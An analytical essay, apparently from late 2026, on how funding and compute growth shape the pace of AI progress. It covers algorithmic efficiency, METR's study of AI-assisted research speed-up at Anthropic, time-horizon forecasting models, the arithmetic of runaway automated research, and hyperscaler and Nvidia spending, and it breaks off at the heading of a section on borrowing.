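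*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work credited to algorithms between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team ran small-scale experiments on the main innovations, which explained less than a tenfold gain, and estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold. After allowing for scale, they could account for 6,930-fold. Most of that came from replacing long short-term memory with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, so developers could not have obtained most of this gain without larger budgets, although it is usually credited to algorithms.

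Finding better methods also takes compute. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and much of the rest went to experiments. A developer that could run only small tests would have rejected the new method in the example above. A funding cut may therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute, and a forecast that treats the two as independent will understate the delay.

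Small budgets can still produce large savings. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes how Magic, a company developing AI coding agents, matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute, in a run that cost about $0.5 million. A run costing about $4 million then beat every publicly available pretrained model at predicting text. Magic estimates that matching this result with DeepSeek's recipe would have cost more than $100 million. These figures exclude the research that made the final runs so cheap, but they suggest that developers had left large efficiency gains unexploited while money was plentiful.

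### AI's own contribution to AI research

If AI systems can do AI research, developers might keep up the pace without ever larger budgets. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on a model released in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, though AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the steady upward trend on Google DeepMind's internal capability index, and the company credited more compute and organisational investment.

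Automating part of a job may speed up the whole job only a little. If coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before. Todd similarly judged earlier in 2026 that AI had made the industry's researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that by the end of November, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was crediting Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. His interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but the October report could not cover the models that came after Argon.

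The evidence of acceleration is stronger at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's performance data, compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

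METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of this acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic's pace without the assistance would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

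At least part of the speed-up has a simpler explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR's estimate is compatible with this, because it gives factors other than AI assistance a larger role in late 2025 than now.

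Productivity figures from inside the companies are harder to interpret. METR (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate of about a fourfold gain and an estimate of about twofold from METR's own research, and notes that both sources urged caution. Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code, but that does not mean they did eight times as much research.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

The most dramatic recent figure comes from OpenAI, and it measures something narrower. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. A model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability to the word or word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the model always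 gives the correct word or fragment a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11.

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right answer rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

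OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, not money. Raschka wanted to see loss plotted against training compute, because much larger runs could explain the faster fall. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this is roughly what happened. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power it already had but had been unable to use. If so, the faster progress was a delayed return on earlier spending.

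The record fits that account reasonably well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The fitted lines imply that loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, only about twice the earlier rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but accepts that OpenAI had little held-out text to test on and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the scores.

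None of this contradicts Google DeepMind's finding, because the companies are different and loss measures only pretraining. Anthropic's chief scientist points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that it leaves out reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Conversely, capability indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR suggested in December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

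A sevenfold faster fall in loss therefore does not mean that AI progress is seven times faster. Google DeepMind's index and METR's study of Anthropic measure ability more directly, and their results differ by much less. The index shows no clear change in pace, while the study found that the pace roughly doubled. Both could be correct if Anthropic uses AI more effectively in research, or if it was catching up on reinforcement learning.

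AI progress would still depend on money even if research productivity doubled permanently. In the formula from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute, so doubling productivity would make up for a three-quarters cut in compute. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips, so the cut would also leave a company with less AI labour, and its productivity would probably not stay doubled.

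### Why trends cannot isolate the effect of money

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows the difficulty. Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 powers of ten, while the best score rises 14 points a year. Suppose the score gains a points for each tenfold increase in compute and b points a year from everything else, such as talent and ideas. The trend then tells us only that

0.7a + b = 14

Suppose a measures the effect of compute growth on progress, and b is the rate of progress without that growth. If a is 20, b is zero, and progress stops when compute stops growing. If a is 10, b is 7, and progress continues at half speed after compute stops growing. Both versions fit the past equally well, so more data of the same kind couldn't show which is right.

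Spending is also both a cause and a result of progress. It helped produce ChatGPT and GPT-4, and their success then attracted the money behind the 2023 surge in chip sales. Their success also attracted researchers and raised expectations, so the money, the researchers and the expectations could each have contributed to the progress that followed.

A better test would be a period when one input stalled while the others continued, and OpenAI's pretraining difficulties come close to that. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, but its best score on the index rose from 126 to 155. Progress continued despite the failure of one method because the company could put money and people into another, which would have been harder if money had been short.

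Z.ai and MiniMax have far smaller budgets than OpenAI. In Epoch AI's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152 in June 2026, about seven months after the frontier passed that level, and MiniMax-M3 scored 148, about ten months behind. Each score's uncertainty is equivalent to several months of progress, but the smaller budgets seem to have set these companies back by roughly a year or less. They could also learn from the leaders, as MiniMax did from Claude, whereas leaders that lost their funding would have nobody ahead of them to copy.

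## Models of how a spending slowdown delays AI

To estimate what would happen if spending on AI stopped growing, forecasters have to assume how AI's abilities depend on compute, because they can't estimate this from past trends alone. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete. They applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, under which the company's compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years.

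### From compute to time horizon

Let C be training compute and A the gain in efficiency from better methods. The model assumes that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, the product of the two:

Y = F(AC)

F can be any smooth function at this stage. A second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which developers use to try out research ideas. The exponent λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experiments raise that rate, and past progress lowers it. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects balance when

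growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues then use history to work out F. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the time horizon each grew at a roughly constant rate. In this model, that requires a 1% increase in effective compute to lengthen the time horizon by the same percentage, γ, every time. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of total research compute, K, then

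growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of K

The paper estimates γ at about 0.454 and cites an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the multiplier on the growth rate of K is about 0.89. Ten times as much compute then makes the time horizon 7.7 times as long. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and better methods from extra experiments contribute a factor of 2.7. Counting only the training runs would therefore leave out almost half the effect of a slowdown.

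Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months. Ten doublings, which make it about a thousand times as long, take 40 months. If the growth rate of compute halves after month 12, three doublings have already happened and the other seven take eight months each:

12 + 7 × 8 = 68 months

The slowdown delays the goal by 28 months. A goal two doublings further away would take 84 months instead of 48, a delay of 36 months. Each extra doubling after the slowdown begins adds four months to the delay, so the same slowdown delays difficult goals more than easy ones. The delay is also longer at 80% reliability, because a system's 80% time horizon is shorter than its 50% time horizon and has further to grow after the slowdown begins.

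### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F has the form the model needs, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, as long as the training methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes trained using the same methods. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the time horizon from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly, but less carefully than METR normally does.

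The researchers fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. That slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Llama models of every size had trained on the same amount of text, so some sizes used their compute less efficiently. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same training loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

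Some flattening remained. Letting the slope fall as compute increased raised the fit to 0.972 and lengthened the predicted delays. For systems with a one-week time horizon, the delay grew from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing, the headline delays are too short.

The test supports a steady relation between training compute and ability, but it covers only two families, both from before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. It also does not check the model's most disputed assumption, that a shortage of experimental compute limits the search for better methods. The same data imply that better methods multiplied effective compute by 3.5 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the estimate is only a weak guide to how much of the progress came from methods.

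### Time horizons since the forecast

Since then, METR's time horizons have grown much faster than the trend behind the forecast, in which they doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks, found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. It estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. About three weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

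METR's tests then became too easy to measure the best models precisely. From May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

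Progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, as it did on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post from early in the year, attributed the speedup to reinforcement learning and argued that ability depends less on compute than people had thought. It predicted that the pace would return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November figures don't yet show this slowdown.

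The faster pace could remove part of the predicted delay. Task length has to double about twice to go from a 40-hour working week to a working month of about 167 hours, which takes a little over seven months at the current rate. Systems that can do month-long benchmark tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive around mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 plans was due to begin.

Real work is much further off. In November, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published data on how well AI systems do the tasks that their own staff give them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data with estimates based on METR's chart. The chart-based time horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google.

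A time horizon of 16 minutes would have to double 9.3 times to reach a working month. Even at METR's current pace, that would take until about mid-2029, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend on the chart. A slowdown in 2028 could therefore delay the automation of real work by years, even if it came too late to affect the benchmark.

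There is also some doubt about how to read the chart. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from models progressing through this easier range.

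Outside that stretch, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as a model with a constant doubling time assumes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also found that doubling times changed by less than 10% when the analysis allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would move a milestone by only four months.

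### If spending stops growing

A developer whose budget stops growing can still rent more compute each year, because chips get better. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), a forum essay on the limits of AI investment, uses an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 1.39 times as much computing power each year after inflation. Suppose the developer's compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as total sales of AI computing power since 2024. With a flat budget and price-performance rising 1.4-fold a year, the logarithmic growth rate falls to

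ln 1.4 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.37

or 37% of its previous level. Epoch AI's newer price-performance figure, 1.49-fold a year since 2023, gives 44%. In Whitfill's model, a time horizon that had doubled every four months would then double about every 11 months (or nine, with the newer figure). If the budget stopped growing after month 12, the ten doublings in the earlier example would take 88 months instead of 40.

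The delay from a single budget cut can depend more on how soon growth resumes than on how deep the cut was. If a developer halves its budget and then keeps it flat, hardware improvements of 1.4-fold a year take about two years to restore its old level of compute, since 1.4² is about 2. If its compute instead resumes growing 2.5-fold a year immediately after the cut, it recovers in nine months.

All these calculations assume that progress responds quickly to compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the delay between buying chips and releasing a model, and estimate that the rate of algorithmic progress adjusts within months while compute is growing fast. A commenter on Nesov's essay thought the adjustment would take much longer, because developers need time to learn to manage larger training runs, and when growth stops they can learn to use their existing chips and staff better. The commenter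 guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if developers stopped adding compute and staff.

OpenAI's pretraining record gives this some support if, as gw argues, two years of research produced its gains all at once in early 2026. A two-year lag would shorten the delay in the worked example from 28 months to four. If compute growth halves at month 12 but progress slows only at month 36, nine doublings are complete by then, and the tenth arrives at month 44. Goals that need more doublings would be delayed longer, because progress stays slower after month 36.

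### Longer waits for larger projects

Spending could slow without a crash. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger projects take longer, and that investors will want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. A thousandfold expansion in one step would be extremely expensive if it turned out to be a mistake, so companies are more likely to expand in stages. Each stage lasts at least as long as the lead time, the time from planning an AI project to releasing the system.

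| What the developer needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

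Epoch AI roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, the total would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. Accounting for longer lead times moves the estimate to about 2035.

The delay is about five years, even though the lead time itself grows by less than two, because the extra waits add up. Getting from $15 billion to nearly $800 billion takes five rounds of 2.2-fold growth. Each round adds about a third of a year to the lead time, so the extra waits are roughly 0.3, 0.7, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 years. If each round has to wait for the one before, they total about five years.

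Companies do not always wait to finish one data centre before ordering the next, especially if they fear losing a race. Elon Musk's company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that governments could pay for much faster construction, and that lead times might grow only half as much as it estimated. Training compute for the leading language models was still growing fivefold a year in November 2026, so any effect of longer lead times had not yet reached the largest training runs.

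The argument applies to a developer's total stock of compute, so this does not refute it. Epoch AI expected that developers could keep training runs growing for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. If a developer triples the share of its research compute that goes to training, from 10% to 30%, without buying any chips, its experimental compute falls by 22%. Whitfill's equations suggest that, after methods have adjusted to the loss of experiments, its time horizon ends up about 48% longer than it would otherwise have been, or a little over half a doubling. The developer can do this only a few times before it runs out of experiments to cut.

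### Nesov's slowdown

Nesov reached a similar conclusion from the cost of the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Nesov expected the company's data centre in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 much better chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system. That means computing power would grow by a factor of 3.55 a year. The cost of such systems was rising by a factor of 2.35 a year, and at that rate one would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

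Nesov thought a $140 billion system was barely plausible and a $770 billion one unaffordable unless AI had become an enormous commercial success. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres approached $1 trillion a year in 2026, so $140 billion for one system no longer looks extraordinary. But a single developer would need most of a year's worldwide spending at that level to reach $770 billion.

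Once budgets stop growing, computing power can grow only through better price-performance. Nesov calculated that the computing power of the largest training system would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase at 1.4-fold a year would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49-fold a year shortens the wait from 22 years to 19. A commenter who reasoned from chip supply expected 1.56-fold annual growth, partly because factories would keep expanding and chipmakers would have to accept lower profits. That rate would shorten the wait to 17 years. Nesov replied that cutting profit margins would help only once and would save less than three years.

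The second 2,000-fold increase might also achieve less than the first, because developers may run short of good training text. Nesov estimated that an efficient model trained on the $140 billion system could need as many as 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, contained about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, and much of that text was of poor quality. Developers can train on good text several times, but each repetition helps less.

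Nesov also feared that reinforcement learning might mostly bring out abilities that a model already had from pretraining. One study had found that with hundreds of attempts at each problem, a model without this training could solve more problems than one with it. Reasoning models have since improved rapidly, which makes a low limit on what reinforcement learning can add less likely, though most of the progress has been on tasks with checkable answers.

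### Soon or much later

Many forecasters do not know how much more compute human-level AI would need. If compute grows quickly for a few years and then slowly for decades, that uncertainty produces a lopsided forecast. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people inside AI companies described their timelines as bimodal, or two-peaked. AI would reach human level either during the rapid expansion or after many more years of gradual improvement.

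A simple calculation illustrates the effect of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI needs between one and 100,000 times today's training compute, and considers each of the five tenfold steps in that range equally likely. Three more years of fivefold annual growth would cover 2.1 steps, which gives a 42% chance of human-level AI by then. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year after that, the remaining 58% is spread over 20 years, so the chance added each year falls abruptly from 14 percentage points to three.

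This produces one peak and a long tail, so "two-humped" exaggerates the shape. There would be a second hump only if the yearly chance rose again later, for example because researchers found a new method or investors returned. The calculation leaves out better methods, which would shift some of the tail earlier.

If fast growth ended after two years instead of three, the chance of success within three years would fall from 42% to 31%. The length of the delay would depend on how much compute an AI system needed. A system that needed ten times today's compute would still arrive on schedule, in about 17 months, but one that needed 100 times today's compute would take about six years instead of three. The average delay therefore overstates the effect on goals that developers reach before the money runs short and understates it for goals that they narrowly miss.

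*METR Time Horizons* argued that rapid progress without faster growth in compute had weakened the case for two humps. If developers can find methods as productive as reinforcement learning after spending slows, the long wait would be shorter. But they found reinforcement learning while their research budgets were growing quickly.

### If AI does the research

The main objection to all these projected delays is that AI systems could take over the research and set off a software-only singularity. Whitfill's main model excludes this possibility because it does not include research labour.

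The paper also describes a version that includes it. In the equation for better methods, E becomes

E^(1−α) × L^α

where L is research labour and α is its share of the contribution, about 0.67 at OpenAI. The company's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Human hiring therefore provides little protection. With these estimates, if compute had been growing 3.5-fold a year and then stopped, research labour would have to grow about 21-fold a year to keep the time horizon on its old path.

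AI systems might grow that fast for a while. Better methods let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better methods. If research labour rises in proportion to A while the number of chips stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ−β). That rate keeps rising if α × λ/β is greater than 1 and falls if the product is less than 1. OpenAI's figures give 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, so each round of improvement would be weaker than the last.

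A modest change in the assumptions reverses this result. Better methods may make each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run. If effective labour rises with the square of A as a result, the product doubles to 1.27 and progress keeps accelerating. Nobody has measured these quantities well. In a 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Anson Ho and Whitfill argued that the data behind this debate are weaker than most people realise and called for experiments.

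If a runaway had already begun, losing funding might slow it only moderately. Halving a developer's chips would reduce the pace of research by 29% if that pace scales with the square root of the number of chips, as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Progress that would have taken 12 months would then take 17. A funding cut would matter more if it came before AI could do most of the research, because it would delay the start of the runaway as well as slow it afterwards.

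AI had not reached that point by November 2026, despite METR's estimate that it had helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work, and to choosing a research direction, because success is hard to define or slow to confirm. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

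Even excellent AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. The formula with α lets extra labour make up for any shortage of compute, which is probably too optimistic. If a new idea works only at large scale, a thousand AI researchers with one large cluster may still have to wait for the same test. AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips has to choose between more researchers and more experiments.

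More chips would not remove every limit on the pace of research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that most models of runaway AI progress assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up research by the same proportion. But two teams that make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one, and many experiments have steps that depend on earlier steps. A developer with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them sooner.

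Trammell adds to the usual model the technology for dividing and coordinating research, such as software that lets many AI agents work as a team. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI research effort grows, progress runs away as in the usual model. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI methods in general, progress still runs away, but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to support steady growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

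AI researchers can share code and experiment records immediately, and new copies don't need years of training, so replacing human researchers with them might bring a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually learn to make AI researchers more varied than any human team.

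Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. The result would also help predict how much a funding cut would slow research. A developer with more AI researchers than it can coordinate could switch some off with little effect on its progress, but the same cut would immediately slow a developer that can use all of them.

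## Revenue, borrowing and the market fall of 2026

Companies were spending more on AI in early December 2026 than ever before, but many were finding it harder to raise money. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had reported record sales in November. But technology shares had fallen sharply since October, analysts had cut their forecasts for later years, and lenders were demanding much higher returns from neoclouds, the companies that rent out AI chips.

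### How products pay for research

Customers who only want help with software also fund work on general AI. When a software company pays for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, Anthropic can spend the money on research in any area. Claude Code runs on a general model, so research that improves the model's reasoning also improves the tool, which can bring in more customers.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had $1.8 billion of revenue left after paying for the compute that served its customers. Its research compute cost more than twice that, and it also had to pay its staff, so it used investors' money to cover the difference.

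Anthropic's position has since improved. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026) reports that its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital expenditure, turned positive in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter. At that rate, revenue would grow fivefold in a year, though growth was faster in the first quarter, when annualised revenue more than tripled.

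Free cash flow does not include payments a company has committed to but not yet made. In 2026 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to another, Lambda, according to *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic will probably need its sales to keep growing to pay for that compute.

At the end of November, OpenAI was still trying to raise $20 billion from investors, and its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $10 billion less than planned. If it lasted a year, that shortfall would equal almost half the amount OpenAI was trying to raise.

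Serving customers also uses chips that could run experiments. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and splits them evenly between customers and research. Over the next year, its compute grows 2.5-fold, to 250 units. If customers' use also grows 2.5-fold, research gets 125 units. If customers' use quadruples, they take 200 units and research gets the same 50 as before. A very successful product can therefore hold research back for a while, unless the developer raises prices, limits use or finds a way to run the model with less compute.

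In the longer run, revenue from customers can fund more research than serving them displaces. In 2025, Anthropic earned about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, which left 67 cents for other costs, including research. But if data centres are late and chips are scarce, a developer may not be able to turn today's sales into research compute for a year or two.

### What it costs to stay on trend

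The computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, spending must grow each year by a factor of

2.5 / 1.4 ≈ 1.8

to keep up that pace. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan roughly $740 billion of capital expenditure in 2026. The table shows what would happen to that amount if it grew fast enough to stay on trend, with the older price-performance figure of 1.4 and with Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49. The last column gives the average of analysts' forecasts from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

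| Year | Needed if price-performance grows 1.4-fold a year | Needed if it grows 1.49-fold a year | Analysts' consensus for hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $740 billion | $740 billion | $777 billion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | $1.2 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | $2.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.2 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

The $740 billion is a rough starting point, because it includes some non-AI spending, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out neoclouds and Chinese companies. The growth rate matters more, since any budget that grows 1.8-fold a year rises almost sixfold in three years.

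Analysts expect nothing like that. If hyperscalers spend $1.1 trillion in 2029 and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year as the year before, they will buy about four times as much new computing power as in 2026, but the trend requires almost 16 times as much. That shortfall would delay the more distant goals in Whitfill's model by years, even without a large fall in spending.

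Higher forecasts also fall short of the trend. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine large cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). That is growth of at least 57%, but the trend requires 79%. Some of the increase will also pay for more expensive components instead of more computing power.

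In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years, or an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year. Parekh gave the same percentage when comparing AI with railroads and electrification. If Parekh took it from this estimate, it describes construction planned up to 2032, not a level that AI investment has already reached.

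These sums would be easier to raise if AI were earning enough to repay them. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Dina (2026), in *AI infrastructure spending*, reports Gartner's warning that companies may have to write down $3.5 trillion of this spending, which means admitting that what they bought is now worth less than they paid. Comparing spending with revenue through 2030 somewhat overstates the shortfall, because chips bought in 2029 and 2030 would keep bringing in revenue for several more years. But the revenue also has to pay for electricity and staff, so even a much smaller gap could leave investors with losses.

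### What Nvidia actually sold

Nvidia's sales are the best quick check on whether companies are really buying. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of this, 110% more than a year earlier.

That is faster than the trend in Epoch AI's figures, which imply that spending on chips rises by about 70% a year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $51 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so 70% growth would have brought it to $87 billion. Actual revenue was almost a quarter higher.

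Only part of the extra money paid for additional computing power. Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes sales of networking equipment, and memory for AI chips has become more expensive, so revenue can grow faster than computing power. This makes revenue a poor measure of how much research developers can do.

Nvidia's data-centre sales also cannot keep growing by 110% a year for long. They are running at about $430 billion a year, and three more years of such growth would bring them to $4 trillion, nearly four times what analysts expect hyperscalers to spend in total in 2029.

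Nvidia's forecast already suggests slower growth. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, an increase of 12%. That quarter includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Revenue per week would therefore rise only about 4%, after rising 20% in the previous quarter. Companies often publish forecasts that they expect to beat, so the real slowdown may be smaller.

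According to the filing, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion worth of data-centre products. Other customers, including neoclouds and ordinary businesses, bought $47.5 billion worth, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. These figures imply that hyperscalers' purchases grew by about 70% and that other customers accounted for more than half of the total increase. Many of these other customers depend on borrowed money, so Nvidia's growth now relies heavily on lenders.

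Nvidia's sales figures are probably sound, but they are a little less certain than usual. On 4 December, the company said it could not file its full quarterly report on time because a board investigation of its founder, Jensen Huang, and a former executive had found weaknesses in its financial controls. Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026) reports that Nvidia had not missed such a deadline since 2006. The company said it had found no resulting errors in its published accounts, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses* (2026).

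### How borrowing became harder

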